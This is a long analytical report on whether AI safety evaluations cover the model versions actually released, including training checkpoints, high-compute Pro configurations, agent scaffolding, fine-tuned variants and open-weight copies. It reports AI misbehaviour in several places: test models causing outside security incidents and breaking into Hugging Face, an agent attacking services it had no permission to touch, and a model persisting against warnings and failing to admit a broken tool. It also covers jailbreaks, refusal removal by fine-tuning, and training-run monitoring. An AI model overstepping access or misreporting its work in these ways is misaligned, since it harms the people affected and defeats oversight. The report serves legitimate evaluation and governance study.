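| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 (2025) | Not stated | Match unknown |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026) | Final version by default | Biology experts mostly used an earlier helpful-only checkpoint |
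| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Depends on the test | Two biology scores come from a helpful-only version, and Gray Swan attacked a checkpoint |

The evidence on Google is a year old, and the company may have become more explicit since then.

Readers may know that the tested weights match the released ones and still not know how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with a reporting checklist called STREAM. The checklist covers the exact model version, the active safeguards, and the methods testers used to bring out the model's abilities. Of its 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly satisfied by one or more of the reports, but none of the reports gave full details of those methods.

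### Why testers work with earlier versions

Some of the most informative tests are slow. Mowshowitz describes a biology exercise for Mythos 5.2 in which 16 participants in each of two scenarios had 16 hours to complete a difficult task with the model's help, and graders then assessed their reports. With time to recruit experts and analyse the results, such a study can easily take weeks. If training continues during that time, the results apply to a checkpoint that is already weeks old.

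The developer could stop training until the study ends, but when releases follow each other closely, a pause uses up much of the time between them. Anthropic's card for version 5.1 is dated September 1, and the company launched version 5.2 on November 9, 69 days later. A three-week freeze would take up 30% of that interval. Reed and colleagues note that pre-release testing sometimes happens under significant time pressure.

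Developers often give outside testers an early version because the findings are most useful while the developer can still act on them. According to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, the UK's AI Safety Institute had early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer. The institute found seven universal attacks, meaning jailbreaks that work for many kinds of harmful request, and OpenAI fixed all seven before release.

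The version that shipped differed from the tested one because OpenAI had made fixes in response to the test. OpenAI would get no credit for this under a rule that counted only tests of the final version. But the early test can't show that the fixes work. To check them, testers have to repeat the seven attacks on the final version, and preferably try some new ones, since a fix for a known attack may not stop a slightly different one.

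Some mismatches between the tested and released versions are deliberate, as with helpful-only versions, which haven't been trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic gives outside evaluators versions of a model with and without this training.

### Several checkpoints and a final rerun

A developer can reduce the mismatch without repeating every slow study. It can run the full set of tests on a late checkpoint and a smaller, faster set on several checkpoints, then repeat the fast set on the version it intends to release. If scores on the fast set have barely changed since the slow study, its results probably still apply.

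Suppose a developer runs a two-week expert study in biology on one checkpoint and a one-day automated biology test on that checkpoint and two later ones. Automated scores of 61%, 62% and 62% would suggest little had changed. Scores of 61%, 66% and 72% would be a good reason to repeat the expert study, or at least to assume that the released model is more dangerous than the one the experts used. The middle score helps show whether the model was still changing when training ended.

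Anthropic followed much of this approach with Mythos 5.1, testing several checkpoints as well as the release candidate. The released model has strict coverage for the tests Anthropic ran on it directly. It has only inherited coverage for the expert biology work done on an earlier checkpoint, and that coverage depends on how similar the two versions are. Without technical proof of which checkpoint went through which test, outsiders have to rely on the developer's records.

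### What a small rerun can miss

A small rerun can detect a large change in an ability that it tests directly. Smaller changes can disappear in random variation. Suppose the fast test has 100 tasks and a checkpoint solves about half of them. If chance affects each task independently, the margin of error for the difference between two checkpoints is:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.14

The final version would have to score about 14 percentage points higher or lower for the developer to be reasonably confident that it had changed. With 1,000 tasks, the margin shrinks to about four points. Giving both checkpoints the same tasks usually reduces it further.

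More tasks don't help if the test is too easy or has the wrong format. Reed and colleagues cite a virology test on which OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% when they had to choose one correct answer to each question. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, later tested both models on a harder version that required them to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Two checkpoints from the same training run normally differ less than o1 and o3 do, so an easy test is even less likely to show a difference between them.

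A rerun can also test the wrong behaviour. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. If a change like this happened late in training, a rerun with only longer conversations would probably miss it. An overall score can also hide such differences. Compared with Anthropic's Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 was less likely to ignore explicit constraints but more willing to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify.

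Rerunning every evaluation on a later checkpoint would still miss some failures. For example, the long-running model that OpenAI paused in 2026 misbehaved in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured.

The developer should therefore choose which tests to rerun based on what the last stage of training was meant to change. If that stage was two weeks of training on long coding tasks, a quick biology quiz on the final version is weak evidence of safety. The developer would need to repeat some long coding tests, even though they are slow.

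### Testing while training continues

An unreleased training checkpoint counts as deployed, and so belongs in the coverage fraction, only if employees use it for real work. Other checkpoints can still cause harm, because developers let models run code and use tools during training and testing. In July 2026, models under internal testing caused security incidents outside the organizations developing them, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*.

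Testing at fixed steps of training can catch problems early. OpenAI's first safety framework, from 2023, called for evaluations for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. At each step, testers would fine-tune the model to bring out dangerous abilities, then evaluate it with and without safety measures.

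If a rule requires a test each time the computing power used in training doubles, the gaps between tests get longer as training goes on. If a company uses computing power at a constant rate for 64 days and first tests the model on day 1, the later tests fall on days 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. The rule requires no test between day 32 and day 64, when the model is close to its most capable. With a test at every fourfold increase, the last gap runs from day 16 to day 64. A rule that also required a test every week would prevent these long gaps.

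Abilities can emerge within a single step. *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites evidence that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. It argues that something else could change a model's risks over a threefold increase or less, so OpenAI's narrower steps would be safer than Anthropic's if OpenAI could keep to them.

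Steps based on compute also work poorly for reinforcement learning. Developers often use it late in training to make a model better at long tasks or at using tools, and a modest amount of extra compute can change the model's behaviour considerably. A run might finish before reaching the next doubling of compute.

### OpenAI's safety documentation for training runs

OpenAI tightened its rules for reinforcement learning after the July incidents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a two-week pause in this training for the latest models the company intended to deploy. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards. It now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

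The smaller runs won't reveal a behaviour that appears only in the larger run, just as tests of an early checkpoint won't reveal one that develops later. OpenAI therefore also relies on monitoring. Its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. The new system checks a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

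OpenAI's guidelines of September 28 called for structured documentation, which would ideally amount to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Other safety-critical industries have long relied on such arguments.

A safety case for training has to cover models that don't exist yet. The developer can test the checkpoint from which a run starts, but not the ones that the run will produce. The argument must therefore rest partly on the developer's ability to contain a model that turns out worse than expected. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, OpenAI wants the documentation to cover three subjects:

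- **Alignment training.** Developers check the training data, repair tasks that a model can cheat on, and track whether it recognises tests and changes its behaviour.
- **Containment.** They secure the isolated environments in which the model runs, keep attacking them to find weaknesses, and store tamper-proof records of what the model does.
- **Monitoring.** They set deadlines for responding to high-priority alerts, and the run pauses automatically if nobody responds in time.

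Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk separately, and writes a dissent report. The training team must respond to the report. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must start its plan for pausing all the affected runs.

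The dissent report and the individual vetoes are useful because they don't require a majority to agree that something is wrong. But the author of the dissent report and the leaders with a veto all work for the company whose schedule a pause would delay. 卜 recommends that auditors have enough access to verify the argument. This would help if the auditors are independent and can examine the evidence before the run continues.

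OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and it calls full safety cases an aspiration. It acknowledges that matching the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The documentation also can't replace a count of evaluations. If a run produces 50 checkpoints and the developer evaluates two, a good safety case might justify continuing the run because of strong isolation and monitoring, but 48 checkpoints would still be untested.

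## The same model with more computing time, new tools or new scaffolding

A developer can test the exact weights it ships and still sell a more capable system than the one it tested. It can do this by letting the model think longer, try a problem several times, search the web, or divide a job among copies of itself. None of this changes the weights, so there is no new model to test and often no new system card.

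### How a system improves while its weights stay fixed

The simplest method is to try several times and keep the best attempt. If a model solves a task with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared how developers had tested for dangerous capabilities. It found that Anthropic reported whether any of 30 attempts at a hacking puzzle succeeded, while OpenAI reported whether any of 12 did. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 79% chance of at least one success in 30 attempts and a 46% chance in 12, so the same model would look much more dangerous under Anthropic's method. Google DeepMind and Meta mentioned neither tools nor repeated attempts, and DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu reported no tests.

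Extra attempts are only useful if something can pick out the good ones. In a hacking puzzle, capturing the flag shows that an attempt worked. A question about why a lab experiment failed has no such check, so the system might have another copy of the model judge the answers, or take a vote among them. OpenAI used the most common of 32 answers for its multiple-choice biology questions. Voting favors the answer the model already tends to give. On a question with two possible answers, a majority vote among three independent attempts raises a 60% chance of being right to 65%, but lowers a 40% chance to 35%.

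Longer reasoning lets a model check its work and abandon a bad approach. Tools help with tasks a model does badly on its own, such as doing long arithmetic or giving this morning's exchange rate. Memory lets an agent that read a company's contracts on Monday use its notes on Thursday. One agent can also divide a job among others, for instance by having 20 agents each examine a different part of a program.

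### Measured gains

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) allows a fairly clean comparison because GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run with more parallel computing. On a set of biochemistry problems, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32% and Pro scored 39.26%. The older GPT-5.4 Thinking had scored 30.97%, so on this test the extra computing raised the score about five times as much as the move from GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.5 did.

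Another test covers practical knowledge relevant to making biological weapons that people normally learn only by doing the work. Experts' consensus answers score 80%. GPT-5.5 scored lower than that, while Pro scored 81.67%.

Models can complete many more hacking tasks when they are allowed to retry. Irregular, a security company, tested OpenAI's models on ten long attack scenarios. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 27% of attempts and solved six at least once. These figures are rough because there were only ten scenarios, but an attacker who could keep retrying with Sol, the older model, would have solved about as many as an attacker who used Astra once on each.

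The amount of computing can change which of two models scores higher. On a benchmark that tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, GPT-6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6 Sol when both wrote a similar amount of text. But by writing much more, GPT-5.6 Sol reached a maximum of 30.3%, compared with 22.1% for GPT-6 Sol.

A test's time limit can also change its result. OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 subagents, which are helper agents that a main agent starts, and had it attack a widely used browser. Experts supervised but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. A test that stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. OpenAI doesn't report a run without subagents, so it is unclear how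 much the subagents contributed.

### How OpenAI has tested its Pro models

OpenAI sells Pro versions of many of its models for difficult work. They are slower and cost more.

When OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025, it referred readers to the system card for o3, since the underlying model was the same. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, objected that a *system* card is meant to cover more than the model. He thought that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because the results would barely differ, it should have said so. Mowshowitz wanted to see o3-pro's own scores on the charts.

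OpenAI gave a better explanation in August. In the GPT-5 card, it said it had not rerun most tests on the Pro version because results for the ordinary reasoning model were "strong proxies" for it. It made an exception for biology, because the ordinary model was already near the High threshold and extra computing could raise its scores.

| Pro version | Released | What OpenAI published about testing it |
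|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | June 2025 | A reference to the o3 card |
| GPT-5 Pro | August 2025 | Biology results, with the ordinary model as a proxy elsewhere |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | No separate safety results that researchers could find |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | No separate safety results that researchers could find |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Selected results, with the ordinary model as a proxy elsewhere |

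The two cases in the middle drew the most criticism. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, names the Instant and Thinking versions in its introduction but not Pro. Two outside researchers noticed the gap after they accidentally spent $6,000 running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of Thinking. Without any tools, Pro scored 78.3% on questions about scientific figures, about the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out 56 days later, scored with tools. The researchers guessed that for about two months the world's best system for some biology tasks with potential for misuse had been on sale without published safety results.

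When GPT-5.4 Pro appeared in March 2026, the card again covered only Thinking. They wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, OpenAI had released Pro without any safety evaluations. They did not think it likely to cause a catastrophe, mainly because OpenAI's usual safeguards applied to it. They worried about the precedent and about outsiders getting a false picture of what the best systems could do.

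A reader then pointed them to the o3-pro statement. They added the one from the GPT-5 card themselves and corrected their post. They wrote that Pro was probably the same model with more computing time and some scaffolding, and that other people had raised the issue before. This considerably weakens the original charge that Pro had no coverage, because if Pro runs the same weights as Thinking, it inherited coverage from Thinking's tests.

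But part of the researchers' case still held, because OpenAI itself had thought extra computing could matter enough in biology to justify new tests of GPT-5 Pro. For GPT-5.4 Pro, outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had repeated those tests privately or, if it had decided not to, why. The researchers still recommended that a team of one to three people at an existing organisation quickly test such systems after release.

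Seven weeks after GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI said in the GPT-5.5 card that it generally treats the ordinary model's results as a proxy for Pro's, and tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting could materially change the risk or the safeguards needed. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz considered this fine in most cases.

The practice for GPT-6.2 is harder to establish. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is organised around two models, Astra and Sol, and its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the same two. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a software directory entry, says the model marketplace OpenRouter also lists an "Astra Pro" at the same price per token as Astra. The matching price is consistent with Astra Pro running the same weights and generating more text. But a marketplace listing is weak evidence, and it doesn't show whether OpenAI repeated any tests on Astra Pro.

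A separate test would be more useful in biology and, for Sol, in AI self-improvement, where a high-compute version might cross a threshold that the ordinary one didn't. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI placed both models at Critical in hacking. That is the top level of its framework, so more computing can't raise the rating, although it could still make the models more dangerous. In biology both are at High, and Mowshowitz doubts that they deserve the Critical label but isn't confident about it. In AI self-improvement, Astra has reached High but Sol hasn't.

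### When a test result can carry over

OpenAI's decision about GPT-5 Pro suggests a general rule. Let s be the tested configuration's score, g the largest gain that the added computing, tools or scaffolding could plausibly bring, and T the score at which the developer would consider the system dangerous. The developer can skip the new test only if:

s + g < T

Suppose T is 60 and g is 10, which puts the dividing line at a score of 50. A model that scored 40 could reach 50 at most, so its result can carry over, but one that scored 55 could reach 65 and needs a new test.

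For GPT-5.5, OpenAI published enough to check the rule afterwards. It had decided in advance to investigate further if the biochemistry score rose 30 points above that of GPT-5.4 Thinking, which puts T at 60.97. GPT-5.5 scored 32.32, so g would have had to be at least 28.65 to reach T. That is about four times the gain OpenAI measured, so skipping this test would have been safe. On practical know-how, however, carrying over the ordinary model's result would have given the wrong answer about whether Pro exceeded the experts' 80%. The error would have had little practical effect, because OpenAI already treated GPT-5.5 as High in biology and applied the matching safeguards.

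The score itself is uncertain, so a careful developer would add its margin of error. If a model solves 45 of 100 tasks, the margin is:

1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.10

The margin is about 10 points. With g at 10, the sum is 45 + 10 + 10 = 65, which is above the T of 60, so the model needs a new test. If it had solved 450 of 1,000 tasks, the margin would be 3 points and the sum would be 58, which is below T, so the result could carry over.

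Estimating g is much harder. GPT-6 Astra's results on three of OpenAI's tests for the Critical level in biology illustrate the problem:

| Task | Astra's score | Threshold | Rise needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which virus shells package correctly | 0.528 | 0.600 | 14% |
| Predicting how mutations affect a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 | 50% |
| Predicting which mammals' cells bat coronaviruses can enter | 0.45 | 0.75 | 67% |

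In biochemistry, the Pro setting raised GPT-5.5's score by 21% of its original value. The same proportional gain from more computing would take Astra past the first threshold on these tasks but not the others, though there is no good reason to expect the same gain. Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol all scored between 0.528 and 0.534 on the virus-shell task, which suggests general ability makes little difference to it. So g might be close to zero on that task, and running the test would probably be the cheapest way to find out.

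An estimate of g can also become outdated. OpenAI describes the capability results in the GPT-5.5 card as a lower bound, as it did for o1. If someone invents better scaffolding six months after launch, a result that was safe to carry over at launch may no longer be.

A developer can avoid much of this by testing the strongest configuration and applying the result to weaker ones. If a system with 64 agents and 40 hours can't break into a browser, one agent with an hour is very unlikely to. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-5.5 to rule out the Critical level in hacking. It used setups with a lot of computing and automatic checkers for each stage of an attack, and the model produced no working exploit of critical severity against the standard configuration of any of the chosen software. That is better evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro than a single attempt by the ordinary model would have been.

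### Why alignment results carry over less well

The rule depends on three assumptions that are doubtful for alignment: that one score captures the danger, that more computing raises the score, and that there is a threshold to compare it with.

Before launching dots, its always-on agents, OpenAI reran some of Astra's alignment tests with time budgets between four minutes and a simulated year. It gave the model a deadline, a clock and the ability to wait. Astra never completed an action that an automatic reviewer had prohibited. In 17.2% of runs with four minutes and 15.0% of runs with a year, it kept pursuing something that a warning had ruled out. OpenAI cautions that the lower rate with a year may only reflect less engagement with the task. When its search tool was broken, Astra failed to admit this in 1.6% of answers at its maximum reasoning setting and in 2.5% to 3.3% of answers with the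 time budgets.

Longer budgets therefore had no consistent effect on these tests. The clear deterioration came when OpenAI gave dots a longer chain of tasks and moderate overstepping roughly doubled. Adding any reasonable g to a score from the older tests would not have predicted this, because those tests didn't measure that behaviour.

Teams of agents create a different problem. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of doing something unauthorised during a job. If 64 agents work independently, the chance that at least one does so is:

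1 − 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 47%

Choosing the best of several attempts improves the answer but doesn't undo the side effects of any of them. An agent whose result the system discards may already have emailed a customer or deleted a folder.

Scaffolding can also make a model behave better. In simulated office work, Astra's rate of severe misbehaviour was 0.84% in the dots harness, slightly lower than in OpenAI's coding tool. The two setups also had different rules on when to ask the user for confirmation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the harness.

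Safeguards can also make the same weights produce different results. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several variants built on one checkpoint. With the outer biological classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests about evading the checks meant to catch dangerous orders of genetic material. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused them from the start. A customer or tester who knew only the checkpoint couldn't have predicted which result they would get.

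### Tools and scaffolding that customers add

The configurations discussed so far are ones a developer builds and could test itself, but customers build many others. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the makers of the coding agent Devin were putting Astra into their own harness on launch day. OpenAI also offers a trial feature that lets customers' software hand work to subagents, as TrustList notes. A small company can therefore assemble a team of agents without building the system that coordinates them.

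The defence of OpenAI's approach to Pro models applies here too. Anyone with access to the ordinary model can send it the same question 20 times and ask it to pick the best answer. This only approximates Pro, since customers don't see the model's full reasoning, but a developer can't keep extra computing away from the public just by not selling a Pro version. The safety case for the ordinary model should therefore already account for strong scaffolding. If it does, Pro adds little new risk. Otherwise, the value of g was already too low for the ordinary model.

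A developer sees only part of what a customer has built. It receives the customer's requests and a description of each tool, but the tools usually run on the customer's computers. If a delivery company connects a tool called "update order", the developer can't easily tell whether the tool changes one address or can rewrite the whole order database.

OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions in its own products and its main programming interface, and can pause a conversation that looks seriously wrong. But for some requests through that interface, it can't link the separate steps into one history or stop the job automatically. It doesn't monitor an older interface, in which the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. OpenAI also recognises that a user can do harm by combining permissible steps across sessions, accounts and tools.

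Customers could run safety tests on the systems they build, and they are often the only ones who know which tools and permissions those systems have. The 2025 AI Agent Index found few agent-specific system cards, which suggests that few customers publish results. Rules that require a new assessment when a model gains tools are of limited help, because they mostly apply to the model's developer, who may never learn that a customer has added a tool.

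## Fine-tuned variants and copies of open models

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, unlike adding tools or computing time. It needs far less data and computing than the original training, so many people can afford it. One tested model can have thousands of untested variants.

Who could test a variant depends mostly on who made it.

| Variant | Example | Who could test it | Who does |
|---|---|---|---|
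| The developer's own specialised version | GPT-6 Cyber | The developer and evaluators it invites | OpenAI, with some outside testing |
| A version without refusals, for internal research | The helpful-only versions in system cards | The developer and evaluators with special access | Mostly the developer, for dangerous capabilities |
| A version that a customer trains through a paid service | A hospital group's letter-writing model | The service provider and the customer | The provider, at least at OpenAI and Microsoft |
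| A version that a stranger makes from downloadable weights | A medical version of Alibaba's Qwen3 | Anyone | Academic groups, a few models at a time |

### Specialised versions from the developer

GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on November 5, 2026, is a version of Astra further trained to find software flaws, for people authorised to look for them. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that it has its own system card and a Critical rating in cybersecurity, and that Irregular also tested it. OpenAI reports that it beats Astra on most hacking tasks, while Irregular found the two broadly comparable except on long, multi-step tasks. Astra was already rated Critical, so applying its rating to GPT-6 Cyber would have been correct.

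Refusal rates carry over to variants much less well. In August, OpenAI gave an earlier variant, GPT-5.6-Cyber, the same High rating as the model it came from, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the variant completed 95.0% of requests for advanced hacking help, such as getting past a login system, while Sol completed 1.5%. OpenAI intended this difference. It had trained the variant to refuse less and offered it only to vetted customers.

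OpenAI evaluated the hacking ability of its GPT-5.6-Cyber variant before launch but put off publishing the system card. On launch day, outsiders had only a summary of the results.

For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI added a test based on the Hugging Face break-in. The model gets a difficult assignment and is surrounded by easily hacked services that it has no permission to touch. Riley reports that, without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked those services in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Some customers had been using GPT-5.6-Cyber since August. Its launch evaluations couldn't have included this test, because OpenAI built the test for GPT-6 Cyber's launch.

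OpenAI's specialised biology model also has separate results. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and includes the virus-shell task on which Astra came closest to the Critical threshold.

Other companies give vetted users fewer restrictions, not necessarily by fine-tuning the model. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that Google, for example, offers some defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual cybersecurity guardrails. If the weights are the same, capability results for the model without guardrails apply directly to this version, but tests of the public product's safeguards don't.

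### Versions without refusals

Developers make helpful-only versions of their models for testing. Like training checkpoints, these versions belong in the coverage fraction only if staff use them for real work, such as looking for flaws in the company's own software.

Fine-tuned variants and copies of open models can do damage. OpenAI said the models that broke into Hugging Face were running with reduced refusals for a hacking test.

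Outside evaluators can test these versions only if the developer gives them access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators send prompts and read the answers, though the developer may let them use a helpful-only version. At the highest, they can examine the model's internals and fine-tune it themselves.

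Evaluators often get only the lowest level of access, and for days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and the British government's AI institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues suggest the highest level for models that are much more capable than earlier ones, or when the decision to deploy depends on the results. They acknowledge that a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only version to launch a cyberattack, but think controlled interfaces and legal agreements can probably keep that risk low.

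### Versions customers train through a paid service

A business can upload its own examples to a paid service, which trains a private variant and runs it for the business. The provider can test the variant before making it available, and the customer can test it on the job it will do. Outsiders normally can't access the variant.

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) cites OpenAI and Microsoft guides that describe the companies' safety checks on fine-tuned models. A model checked only for harmful answers wouldn't count as tested for other risks, such as deception.

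That paper is about customers who try to break a model's safeguards on purpose. Well-meaning customers can weaken them too.

### What fine-tuning does to a model's behaviour

Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning on a small, harmless dataset can weaken a model's refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations from later work. Safety training may mainly affect the first few words of an answer, or only a small share of the weights, so further training easily disturbs it. A model may also drift back towards what it learned from the much larger body of text it was originally trained on.

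Studies from 2026 measured the effect by comparing medical models with the models they came from.

| Original model | Measure | Original | After medical fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Refusals on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests | 87.0% | 57.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Refusals on AdvBench, a similar set | 96.0% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Safety score in Japanese medical conversations | 5.60 | 4.50 |
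| Qwen3-32B | Safety score in Japanese medical conversations | 6.40 | 4.85 |
| Qwen3-8B | Failure measure in a clinical stress test (lower is better) | 0.211 | 0.294 |

The Llama results come from *SafeTune* (2026), which trained a clinical assistant on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. The training raised the share of HarmBench requests that the model failed to refuse from 13.0% to 42.5%. Its score on medical exam questions fell only from 52.5% to 50.6%, so a hospital that checked only medical knowledge would have noticed little change.

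Fine-tuning can cause damage that refusal rates don't measure. When the researchers asked how a nurse could take controlled drugs from a cabinet without leaving a record, the fine-tuned model kept repeating a stock sentence about regulations, without answering or refusing. The researchers could reverse much of the loss of refusals in under five seconds by blending the original model's weights back into some parts of the new one, but someone has to test a variant to know that it needs this repair.

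*JMedEthicBench* (2026) reports the Japanese scores. After fine-tuning, the larger model's score fell more than the smaller model's and ended below the original small model's score. A variant of a larger, safer model therefore isn't necessarily the safer choice.

*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) examined clinical errors, such as mishandling contradictory information, rather than refusals. The fine-tuned model did worse than the original on every safety measure.

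Medical fine-tuning can make a model safer or less safe, so knowing that a variant is medical isn't enough to predict the direction of the change. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested models for controlling a robot that looks after patients. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than the models they came from, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. The result for MedGemma depended on the model's size.

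Models that process sound have the same weakness. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that, across tests with three models and four harmless datasets, fine-tuning raised jailbreak success from single digits to as much as 87.12%. That figure is close to a worst case, because the researchers chose which harmless recordings to train on.

Even one customer's variant can be hard to judge from a single test. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a study by Canada's National Research Council, found that trivial changes to the training setup can shift the safety results. It recommends fine-tuning a model several times and testing each result. A provider that trained and tested five copies of every customer's variant would pay five times as much for both.

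The medical models in the table have between 3 and 32 billion weights and are well below the frontier, so these effects may differ in size for a model like Astra. But they are good evidence against assuming a variant inherits its parent's refusals.

### Copies and variants of open models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. After that, the developer can't withdraw the model and usually can't see who is running it. Even an exact copy can be a new configuration, since the person running it chooses the system prompt and the safeguards, if any.

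*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim et al., 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card, and 376 had some field for safety information. Many safety sections contained only general warnings, such as that the model may generate harmful content, and no test results. More popular models didn't have better documentation.

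The cards also rarely had a standard way of disclosing which other models had influenced a model, for example by generating its training data. This makes inherited coverage hard to establish, because a parent's evaluation results can't be applied to a model if the parent is unknown.

Anyone could test these models, but researchers usually test only a small selection. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) started with a survey of popular small models on Hugging Face and typically chose three or four variants of each, including some whose makers had deliberately removed refusals. It warns that organisations may reuse public variants without repeating the original safety training.

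### Testing the worst variant before release

A developer can't test variants that don't exist yet, but it can try to make the most dangerous one itself and test that. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. The paper assumes an attacker who has technical skill, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who lacks the means to build such a model from scratch.

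The team first trained a version that almost never refused requests and kept its general abilities. It then trained the model further in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately on 264 hacking puzzles. OpenAI did not release the resulting weights. The team compared the trained models with other open models and with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged below the High level in both areas.

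The training made a large difference in biology. On long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the experts' baseline of about 20%. Testing only the released version would have revealed almost nothing about what a determined attacker could get from it. The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse than o3 on the rest.

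The training did little to improve the model's hacking. Its scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and without hints it completed none of the simulated network attacks. The model had never refused these tasks, even before the training. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly or giving up too early on a good approach, and more practice at hacking didn't fix these problems.

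According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High in either area, even with this training.

One test of this kind can cover many future variants. Let m be the highest score the developer can reach by fine-tuning the model for harm, and T the score at which it would consider the model dangerous. If

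m < T

then a variant from someone with less skill, data and computing power should also stay below T. The developer doesn't need to know who will make the variants or why. The reasoning resembles the rule for extra computing time, except that the developer measures the gain instead of estimating it.

The test covers only the abilities that the developer tried to maximise. Wallace and colleagues left out AI self-improvement because they thought gpt-oss was far from the High level in that area and would remain so after a little more training. Their results also don't show whether a variant would give dangerous medical advice or deceive its users.

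The limit m may also be too low. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were fairly small and their scaffolding simple, and that further training on the biology texts OpenAI had filtered out might have added more capability. A worst-case test also needs to be repeated as methods improve, but by then the developer cannot recall the weights.

OpenAI's approach went further than the testing of some earlier open models. Wallace and colleagues note that reports on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 had based their estimates of possible harm on how often the released versions refused unsafe requests. Anthropic tests helpful-only versions, which show what a model can do when it doesn't refuse, but not what more it could do after further training for harm.

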